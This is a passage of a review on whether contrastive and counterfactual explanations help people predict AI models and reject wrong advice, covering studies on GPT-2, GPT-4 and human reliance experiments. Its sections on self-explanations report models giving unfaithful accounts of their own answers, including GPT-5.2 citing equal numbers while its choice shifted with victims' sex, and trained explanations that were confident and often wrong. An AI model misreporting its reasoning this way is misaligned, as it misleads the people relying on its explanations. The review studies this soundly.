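A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study features that they extract with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Colin and colleagues developed two tests of such features in which people can't succeed by ruling out wrong options. In one, people study photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic image for a feature, then click where they think it will appear in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words.

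The researchers analysed answers from 377 people about features from six networks. A clicking score of 50 means a click was no better than the average spot in the picture. An ordinary classifier scored 86, and four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, one of these four models, but it had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions.

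Fifty is a low bar, however, because someone who always clicked on the main object might do well without studying any explanation. The tested features probably often appear there, since they were important to the network's classification of some image. The patch experiment showed that such rules of thumb can account for part of people's success. This problem affects the size of each score more than the comparison between models.

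In other recent studies, participants made judgments instead of predictions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated the interpretability of features and single units. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged whether generated images captured what a classifier focused on, and rated written reports about its biases. These ratings show whether people see a pattern, but not whether they could use it to make predictions.

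Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) also used ratings in *FaCT*. They built a network whose output is exactly the sum of contributions from learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow" for a school bus. For each concept, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. The volunteers rated the learned concepts much higher than the channels of a similar network without such concepts. As a control, some volunteers saw only the images, while others also saw heatmaps of where the concept appeared, which isolates what the heatmaps add.

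With heatmaps, ratings were about half a point higher on average for concepts from an early layer, and the increase was smaller for late ones. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot this comparison only for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Each version of a concept had only about four raters, so some of these averages were probably low by chance, and a new group would tend to rate the same concepts higher even if the heatmaps had no effect. The benefit may be real, especially for patterns such as curves that are hard to notice in a busy photograph, but half a point is probably an overestimate.

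### Why plain examples are hard to beat

Plain examples are easy to produce and contain a lot of information about a model. In the grid of animals, people could check whether any attribute varied with the model's output. If every column contains both red and blue backgrounds, the background is probably irrelevant. A counterfactual for one animal can't show this, which may be why the grid group did better on that question. The examples also contain no accidental changes, because no algorithm has edited them.

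In the drink-driving experiment, counterfactuals may have helped only because they supplied extra cases. To help people more than a grid with the same number of images, an explanation has to provide something they can't easily find by comparing examples on their own.

The grid also provides contrast. Its columns let people compare clear Peekies with clear Stretchies, and Borowski and colleagues offered a similar comparison by placing strongly and weakly activating photographs side by side. The tie between counterfactuals and the grid therefore suggests that generated counterfactuals add little overall to the contrast that sorted examples already provide, not that contrast is useless.

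Counterfactuals can help most where examples are weakest, which is when attributes usually occur together or when a bias has many exceptions, as with the animals' colour. The two displays also led to different mistakes, so people might do better with both. The grid could reassure someone who had noticed a slight shift in the background, and the counterfactuals could draw attention to colour. Sixt and colleagues showed each person only one display, so they didn't test this. In the patch experiment, mixing photographs with synthetic images worked no better than using either alone, but neither kind of image showed the effect of a controlled change.

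Showing people many plain examples is not always practical outside an experiment. A bank can't send a refused applicant the records of 50 other customers, and a patient is unlikely to study 50 X-rays. A single counterfactual would be very useful in these cases if it taught people as much as a large set of examples. The animal study does not show that it can, because it kept the number of images equal.

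## Do foils and counterfactual tests help with language models?

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of possibilities, so every prediction has far more foils than anyone could ask about. If naming a foil helps people understand any kind of model, it should help with language models. Yin and Neubig tested this in 2022 on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 is now outdated, but their experiment compared the same explanation with and without a foil, which most of the experiments on tables and images did not do.

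### Why "barking" rather than "crying"?

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary feature attribution usually attributes this mostly to the last word, "from". That word does rule out "bark" and "barked", but "crying" and "walking" fit after it just as well. A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying", since dogs bark more than they cry, and "stop" when the foil is "walking", since people are more likely to want to stop a dog from doing something annoying.

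One of the methods that Yin and Neubig adapted is called gradient × input. Write *q*(barking) for the model's score for "barking", and *x* for the list of numbers that represents one input word inside the model. The gradient ∇*q* measures how quickly the score changes as those numbers change. The two versions of the attribution for that input word are:

- plain: ∇*q*(barking) · *x*
- contrastive: ∇[*q*(barking) − *q*(crying)] · *x*

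The gradient of a difference is the difference between the gradients, so a word's contrastive number is its plain number for "barking" minus its plain number for "crying". The loan example used the same subtraction. Researchers often use the same difference between two scores to measure the effect of activation patching, in which they copy an internal activation from one run of a network into another.

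A second method, erasure, blanks out one input word and records how far the score falls. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the scores of both "barking" and "crying" by 4, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. Plain attribution for "barking" ranks "from" (4) above "dog" (3), but contrastive attribution subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", which gives "from" 0 and "dog" 2.5.

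Yin and Neubig first checked these attributions against grammar, without participants. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong, so a good explanation of that choice should highlight "teenagers". Across 12 kinds of sentence, the contrastive versions generally ranked the deciding word higher than the plain ones did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. The exceptions included sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the foil is "mice". There, plain gradient × input almost always ranked "this" first, while the contrastive version ranked about two other words above it on average. But the plain method tends to highlight the last word before the prediction anyway, which here is "this", so its correct ranking may be a coincidence.

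The large number of possible foils may also be manageable. When Yin and Neubig computed explanations against 10,000 foils, similar foils tended to need similar evidence. For the target "he", words such as "she", "her" and "herself" formed one group. For "black", other colours formed one group and nationalities another. A designer might therefore need only one explanation per group, although someone would still have to work out which group the user had in mind.

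### Ten students and 4,000 predictions

In their user study, Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to read the start of a sentence and choose which of two words, such as "herself" or "himself", GPT-2 had predicted. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, and saw one randomly chosen type of explanation (or none) for each pair. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the model was right in half of the cases. The figures below are percentages.

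| Explanation | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | |
| Plain gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Plain erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations help people predict the model more accurately. Students made 800 predictions in each condition, and adding a foil led to 13 more correct answers with one method and 12 more with the other. A simple comparison of two conditions has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. In their own analysis, which allows for differences between students and between word pairs, the estimated benefit is 1.5 points, with a p-value of .050, the conventional threshold for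 significance.

It's also unclear which cases the benefit came from. In the table, contrast seems to help mainly when GPT-2 was wrong. In the adjusted analysis, it helps when GPT-2 was right (by 2.6 points) and slightly hurts when it was wrong (by 1.0, well within chance). The adjustment can reasonably change the results, because different students and word pairs happened to get different explanations. But an effect that changes this much between analyses is probably small or absent.

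When GPT-2 was wrong, students predicted its choice correctly close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, whatever they saw. When it was right, they were correct about three-quarters of the time even without explanations. They were probably relying mostly on their own sense of which word fitted. That helps only when the model picks the same word, and people who want to understand a model usually care most about the cases where it doesn't.

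This setting was close to ideal for contrastive explanations. Researchers usually have to guess which foil a person has in mind, but here the two words were in the question, and the explanation compared exactly those two. A gain of a point or two is therefore disappointing.

The students also saw each explanation while predicting the output it explained. Hase and Bansal had warned against this because an explanation can give away the answer. Yin and Neubig reply that attributions don't reveal the output in any obvious way, and that they wanted to know whether an explanation helps with the individual case. But they computed each explanation from the word GPT-2 had actually chosen. Contrastive attributions, unlike plain ones, reverse sign when the chosen word and the alternative are swapped. If GPT-2 had chosen "crying" over "barking", every input word would have had the same number with the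 opposite sign. So a student who knows that "dog" favours "barking" only has to check whether "dog" is red (raises the chosen word) or blue (lowers it).

Students seem to have made little use of this trick, or they would have done much better when GPT-2 was wrong. The attributions may have been too noisy for it to work. Still, the study can't show that people learned anything about GPT-2 that they could apply to a new sentence. Yin and Neubig could have tested this by ending each set of 40 sentences with a few that had no explanations.

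### A counterfactual test of an explanation in words

Newer language models can explain their own answers, usually fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging these explanations by counterfactual simulation, the test in which people predict a model's output after a change to the input.

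A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input, whereas a counterfactual test asks people to predict the model's decision on a changed input after they read an explanation of any kind. For example, "the bank refused you because you missed a payment" describes no alternative input, but a researcher can still test it by asking someone to predict the decision without the missed payment. If people predict well, the explanation was informative, but this isn't evidence that they would learn more from counterfactual explanations than from other kinds.

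Chen and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write several related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. People decide what answer to each related question follows from the explanation, or that none does.
4. The original model answers the related questions, and the researchers count how often it gives the answer people inferred.

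If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, people would infer that it will also answer that penguins can fly. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

The main score, *precision*, is the share of related questions on which the model's answer matches the one people inferred, excluding questions for which they could infer no answer. A second score, *generality*, is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. Explanations that cover more varied cases score higher on generality, so "humans do not eat meat" would score higher than "Muslims do not eat pork".

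When crowd workers made the inferences on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning before answering and justifying the answer afterwards showed no clear difference in precision. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about .02). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, people agreed with each other so little that Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the inferences instead, and precision was between 85% and 93%.

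Chen and colleagues call 80% low for questions with two possible answers, and it would be a poor score for someone who relied on the explanations. The study had no control condition, so we don't know how often people would have predicted the model's answers without the explanations. The score also leaves out about four in ten of the related questions, because people could not infer an answer to them. When the researchers had a model write explanations supporting the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that people's inferences depended on what they read.

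### More confidence, little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing control, a condition without explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The follow-ups came from seven methods. Three used language models to write related questions, and four made more controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

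Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement in people's ability to anticipate the model.

The gain in accuracy is also small enough to be chance. Nobody made the second prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the question a second time. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was far larger than what people had learned could justify.

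The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up about whether few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer. When a follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed, people often had to guess.

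### When the predictor is another language model

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask one language model to predict another's outputs. Hong and Roth did this alongside their human study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* used only models as predictors. Gains are in percentage points, and ranges cover the different models or types of explanation in each study.

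| Study | Predictor | Explanations | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | 28 people | GPT-4's reasoning or later justification | 2.0 |
| Hong and Roth | Weaker language model | Reasoning or later justification from three models | 30.2–31.5 |
| Hong and Roth | Stronger language model | Reasoning or later justification from three models | 14.9–15.6 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Self-explanations from 18 models | 3.8–10.8 |
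| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | GPT-5-mini | Step-by-step reasoning from three models | 18.4–24.0 |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | GPT-5-mini | Later justification from three models | 2.8–4.5 |

The most striking difference, between the people and the models in Hong and Roth's study, probably comes partly from the rules. The models could apparently decline to predict, whereas people had to guess. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance and suggests that it often declined. An explanation that only led it to guess more often would have raised its score.

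Models may also be poor substitutes for people. Chen and colleagues found that, on the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implies roughly as well as people agreed with each other. But on the questions that Hong and Roth's volunteers answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Inferring what follows from a text and guessing what another model will do are different tasks, so a model that can replace people in the first can't necessarily replace them in the second.

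Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair came from real datasets and usually differed in only one or two features. Because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, they also report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

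For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of a third. The 18 models' explanations had normalised gains of 11% to 37%, so the best corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. This is good evidence that the explanations contained useful information, at least for another model and for questions with two possible answers.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

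Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should therefore not treat a single run of any faithfulness test as conclusive. This applies here because Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per case. Some apparent contradictions between an explanation and a later answer may just be random variation. This variation would also limit how accurate any predictor could be, so the explanations may be somewhat more valuable than the measured gains suggest.

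A large gain can also come from information that isn't specific to the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the original and follow-up questions were about the same passage of text. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points, but its predictions of two other models' answers also improved, by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task, and only about six points look specific to Llama. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question is when that office was founded. Anyone who reads this reasoning can predict that a competent model will not give a date.

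The same study described feature attributions in words. Naming the passage's most important sentence improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, while naming the most important word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the attribution more fluently, the gain fell to about two points. People may respond to these formats differently.

### Trained explanations that mislead strong predictors

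Related cases from a table or passage are easy to collect, but they don't cover the odd behaviour that people most want explained. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one conversation, the model Gemma misread a short program, getting the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

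Each investigation provides questions with known answers, such as whether renaming the parameters would substantially change how often the mistake occurs. The predictor that tried to answer them from the conversation was always a language model. Repeating each prompt 30 times also reduces the effect of variation between runs.

Karvonen and colleagues first gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of them improved its predictions, though they did change some of its answers, mostly to "this edit would have no effect". With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one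 caused the other.

The researchers then trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using tens of thousands of completed investigations. The training explanations listed causes and the edits that supported them, for example that the model usually gets the range right when the parameters have neutral names. They were therefore counterfactual explanations, and were also subject to a counterfactual test.

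Before training, the models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. A strong predictor can already work out a good deal from the conversation, so trusting a bad explanation reduces its accuracy more than it would a weak predictor's, and the weak predictor may pick up some useful hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues found more positive results because the models in that study explained classifications of tidy records, not strange behaviour in open-ended conversations.

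Other training results also depend heavily on the test. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts tried to make models' written reasoning a better guide to their answers. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method improved results by 35 percentage points when the researchers had planted a hint in the question, but by only two points on more general questions. An ordinary conversation contains many possible causes of an answer, rather than one obvious candidate such as a planted hint.

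Karvonen and colleagues would have concluded that training made the explanations more useful if they had used only weak predictors, and the opposite if they had used only strong ones. We can't infer from either result what would happen with people, who may know less than a strong model about how language models behave but may also be more suspicious of a confident explanation. Hong and Roth's results are not encouraging, because their volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

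## Do these explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Hong and Roth's volunteers were only predicting a model's answers, so their misplaced confidence did no harm, but it could be harmful when people use a model's advice to choose an insulin dose or assess a patient. In experiments on such advice, contrastive and counterfactual explanations have made people follow it more in some cases and less in others. There is much less evidence that these explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

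### Why following more advice can look like better judgement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Researchers often measure it as the share of appropriate responses, but that share can rise even if the ability doesn't improve.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a clear example. Participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of data and was right in 75% of cases. Averaged over all the versions of the advice, 100 cases would divide up like this:

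| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (75 cases) | 54.2 | 20.8 (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice (25 cases) | 15.3 (over-reliance) | 9.7 |

People rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were slightly able to tell the two apart. They responded appropriately in 63.9% of cases, but would have reached 75% by following all the advice. This rate was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice and 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. The additional information did not make people better at recognising wrong advice. The rate was higher because they followed the AI more often and most of its advice was right.

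Suppose someone follows a proportion *p* of this AI's advice without distinguishing right from wrong. Because the AI is right 75% of the time, their share of appropriate responses is 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), or 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Following ten percentage points more advice therefore raises that share by five points. If the AI were usually wrong, following less advice would raise it. An explanation can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how accurate the researchers made the AI.

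Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a related problem with earlier studies. Explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so people would have done best by copying it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people could detect to some extent whether an AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly affect this ability.

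Counterfactuals are also limited because they describe how the model behaves, which isn't enough to show whether its advice is right. The refused loan applicant would have received the full loan with an income of €35,000, whether or not they would have repaid it. A loan officer therefore can't tell from the counterfactual alone whether the refusal was a mistake.

### Insulin advice that people followed too readily

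In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues ran two experiments with a fictional system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. Each experiment split 45 participants without diabetes into three groups. The control group saw no explanations. A second group saw contrastive rules, which are close to counterfactual explanations. One rule, for example, was that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, but would have advised a normal dose above 30. The third group saw two past cases, a similar one where the same advice had been right and a different one where the alternative had been right. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the results can't be due to a poor algorithm for generating them.

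In the first experiment, which tested understanding, people saw the system's advice in 18 cases and then predicted it in 30 new ones. Neither kind of explanation made their predictions significantly more accurate (p = .264), but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large improvement. The rules helped people identify which of three factors had determined the advice, although the control group was already right nearly 70% of the time. People who saw rules also felt they understood the system better than the control group did (p = .001), but this feeling was unrelated to how well people predicted the advice (a correlation of −.007).

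In the second experiment, the system was wrong in a third of cases. People learned the correct dose after each of the first 18 decisions, then made 30 more with the system's advice. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than the control group (p = .049 for rules, p < .001 for examples). The result for rules excludes one person who followed the advice only a third of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made (p = .192).

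Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. This is an inference, because they report only the total amount of advice followed and don't separate over-reliance from under-reliance, but it is a reasonable one. There were only two possible doses, so following one more piece of advice either corrected a decision or made a correct one wrong. Correct decisions would have increased by the same amount as advice followed if all the extra advice had been right, and not at all if half of it had been wrong. They increased slightly, which suggests that the explanations reduced under-reliance but also increased over-reliance.

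The system's mistakes followed a pattern that people could have learned. For instance, the correct dose was higher than usual whenever the temperature was above 26 degrees, but the system advised a higher dose only above 31. People who saw a rule stating the system's threshold and got feedback on the correct dose could have worked out that the system was unreliable between the two temperatures. If they did, it did not noticeably improve their decisions.

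People also seem to have judged the system's accuracy largely by what they expected of such systems. Their average estimate was about 75% in both experiments, although the system was always right in the first and right two-thirds of the time in the second.

Other studies have found similar effects. The price ranges that Röber and colleagues tested made people more willing to let a model decide. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations based on cognitive principles in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them.

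### Knowing enough to judge the advice

Advice is easier to reject if you know something about the subject. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, therefore tested the same explanations on two tasks. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Most people in a pilot study said they knew more about the first subject.

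Participants saw the model's predictions with no explanation or with one of four kinds: feature importance (what the model relies on in general), feature contributions (what it relied on for a particular prediction), similar past cases, or counterfactuals. Each person judged 32 cases, giving an answer before and after seeing the model's prediction.

The explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an expanded version of the study with three experiments, tests whether explanations help people understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. On the unfamiliar task, many kinds of explanation achieved none of these aims. On the familiar task, feature contributions achieved more of them than the other explanations. Ahn and colleagues cite the 2021 study as one in which contrastive explanations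 failed to help people trust the AI to the right degree.

This is evidence against counterfactuals more than against contrastive explanations in general, because there were only two possible outcomes, which made the feature contributions contrastive too. Familiarity probably matters because people have to judge whether the change in a counterfactual should affect the outcome. For example, someone who doesn't know where spruces grow can't tell whether a model is right to change its prediction at a higher altitude.

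In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) also asked people to predict reoffending. Their 559 participants each rated the risk posed by 30 defendants awaiting trial. One control group worked without the model, and another saw only its risk score. The other four groups saw the score with counterfactuals or feature attributions. None of the four explanations made people's ratings significantly more accurate than the score alone did.

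When the model was wrong, however, such as when it gave a high score to someone who did not reoffend, people who saw three varied counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score (p < .05). No other explanation had this effect. But across all cases the counterfactual group's accuracy was slightly lower (0.75 compared with 0.76, where 1 is perfect), so they probably did a little worse when the model was right. We would see the same pattern if the counterfactuals had just made people pay less attention to the score.

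### Therapists, laypeople and a model that was usually wrong

Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* reports the most favourable result for counterfactuals. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to their mouth, and first rated the quality of the movement on their own. They then saw the AI's rating with an explanation and could change their answer.

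Each participant watched eight videos in each of two conditions. In the control condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features that mattered most to the AI's rating. In the other, participants read counterfactuals in addition to the chart, such as how far two measurements of the shoulder and elbow would have to fall for the AI to lower its score from 2 to 0. So the experiment tested the effect of adding counterfactuals to feature attributions. It had no condition in which people saw the AI's rating without an explanation.

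The AI was right about only three of the eight videos in each condition. The seven therapists therefore saw 35 wrong ratings and 21 right ones per condition, and the ten laypeople saw 50 and 30. When people saw counterfactuals, they followed less advice of both kinds:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer of 35 | 6 fewer of 21 |
| Laypeople | 28 fewer of 50 | 4 fewer of 30 |

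In Lee and Chew's study, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people followed, by 46 percentage points. They also increased under-reliance, the share of right advice that people rejected, by 20 points. People followed 39 fewer pieces of wrong advice and 10 fewer pieces of right advice, a net gain of 29 decisions out of 136, or 21%. Lee and Chew report this overall improvement as the reduction in over-reliance.

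Counterfactuals seem to have made the therapists more sceptical of the AI's advice in general. They rejected 31 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 29 points more of the right advice, which helped them only because the AI was usually wrong. If those changes carried over to an AI that was right 80% of the time, the therapists would make about 17 fewer correct decisions in every 100. The laypeople seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong, rejecting 56 points more of the wrong advice and 13 points more of the right advice. Even so, with the more accurate AI, their number of correct decisions would stay roughly the same.

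These counts also exaggerate the effect if people would have disagreed with the AI anyway. The change between people's first and final ratings is a better guide. Wrong advice lowered both groups' performance with or without counterfactuals, but by less with them. Laypeople's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 when they also had counterfactuals. The therapists' score fell by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals added. The four-point difference for laypeople seems too small if counterfactuals stopped them from following more than half of the wrong advice, so some of the difference in the table may have existed before they saw any advice.

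Participants' trust in the AI averaged about 74 out of 100 with the chart and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew note that the lower figure is much closer to the AI's accuracy of 37.5%, and suggest that counterfactuals might help people estimate how accurate a model is. But anything that made people trust this AI less would have brought their trust closer to its accuracy. To show that counterfactuals improve people's estimates, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy and see whether trust changed with it.

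In the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals led to more trust than causal statements. The app in that study did not make mistakes, and each counterfactual was one short sentence. Lee and Chew's participants had to read extra text about joint measurements, which they found more frustrating and more demanding. Annoyance may explain some of their lower trust.

### A language model that argues both sides

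In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The first group saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that gave its verdict. To test a different kind of contrast, the second group saw two arguments by the same model, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The other three groups saw only the claim, search results, or search results with the first group's explanation.

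The verdict in the one-sided explanations was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements in each group, separately for claims where the verdict was right and claims where it was wrong.

| What people saw | One-sided verdict right | One-sided verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Search results | 79 | 54 |
| One-sided explanation | 87 | 35 |
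| Arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |
| Search results and one-sided explanation | 87 | 43 |

People who saw one-sided explanations followed 65% of the wrong verdicts and rejected 13% of the right ones. Seeing arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong (p = .009) and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right (p = .008). Because the verdict was usually right, overall accuracy with both arguments works out at roughly 69%, compared with 74% with one-sided explanations and 73% with search results. The estimates for wrong verdicts are rough because each person judged only about four claims where the verdict was wrong.

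Si and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations reduce over-reliance. But the people who saw both arguments weren't shown a verdict, so they had no advice to follow or reject. They also performed similarly to people who saw search results, which contained neither a verdict nor a contrast. The simplest interpretation is that over-reliance fell because there was no verdict to rely on. Adding a group that saw both arguments and the model's verdict would show whether the contrast helps.

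These arguments are also only loosely contrastive in the philosophers' sense, because they leave readers to decide which side is stronger. In their written reasons, people most often said they had judged which side was stronger. Others noticed that both texts supported the same answer, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the side it was given. For example, its text arguing that more than one spacecraft had visited Neptune mentioned only one visit and some proposals for future missions.

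At other times the model generated a convincing but false fact. When it was prompted to support the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins, its output repeated that ranking as fact, although he actually ranks fifth. Newer models probably produce fewer obvious contradictions, so having them argue both sides may not expose their mistakes as easily.

Search results gave people evidence to check, but people took about two and a half minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI's explanations more said they relied on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to check the evidence.

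### Why a counterfactual might make people reject advice

A counterfactual may help people reject wrong advice by exposing implausible behaviour in the model. A participant in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues thought the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower risk score for having *more* juvenile charges, which is a good reason to doubt a score. But another participant "started ignoring" the counterfactuals because their extreme ages and unrelated crimes made them so different from the actual defendants. A strange counterfactual can come from the algorithm that searches for examples, in which case people can learn little from it about whether the score is right.

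People are also more likely to notice a mistake in advice that is easy to check. In the maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an AI suggested a route, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation highlighted the point where the route crossed a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sorts earlier experiments, including Wang and Yin's, by whether the explanation let people verify the advice. Counterfactuals about loans or insulin rarely reveal an error as obvious as a route that crosses a wall.

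Plain examples may be easier to check than other kinds of explanation. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, people used advice from an image classifier to decide which mushrooms to pick. Photographs of similar mushrooms improved their decisions more than attribution maps or learned concepts did, and all the explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt the classifier.

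Another possibility is that counterfactuals make people think more slowly and carefully, as Lee and Chew predicted. Their participants took longer per decision with counterfactuals (75 seconds, compared with 57), but this may be only because they had more text to read. Careful thought should also help most when someone knows the subject, yet the therapists, who knew far more about stroke than the laypeople, improved less at telling right advice from wrong. That comparison included only 17 people, so it is weak evidence against the prediction.

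The third possibility, that counterfactuals lower people's trust in all advice, fits the therapists' results best and could explain the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues. Lowering trust helps when people trust a system too much, but does harm if they already trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposes that only people whose trust is currently high should be given reasons why the AI might be wrong, in the hope of reducing over-reliance without an equal rise in under-reliance. Warnings might also reduce over-reliance. In *Show Me How* (2025), a chatbot discussed counterfactuals with non-experts, and those who knew about the flaws of language models were more cautious with its answers, although the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly.

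People can also use a counterfactual to judge how close a decision was. One of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants usually lowered the risk rating if a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. This makes sense because a model is often less reliable near its decision boundary. The same approach would have worked well with the insulin system, whose mistakes all occurred when a value was just short of one of its thresholds. The contrastive rules included those thresholds, but people who read the rules still followed more advice than people who did not.

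## Whose alternative, and which counterfactual?

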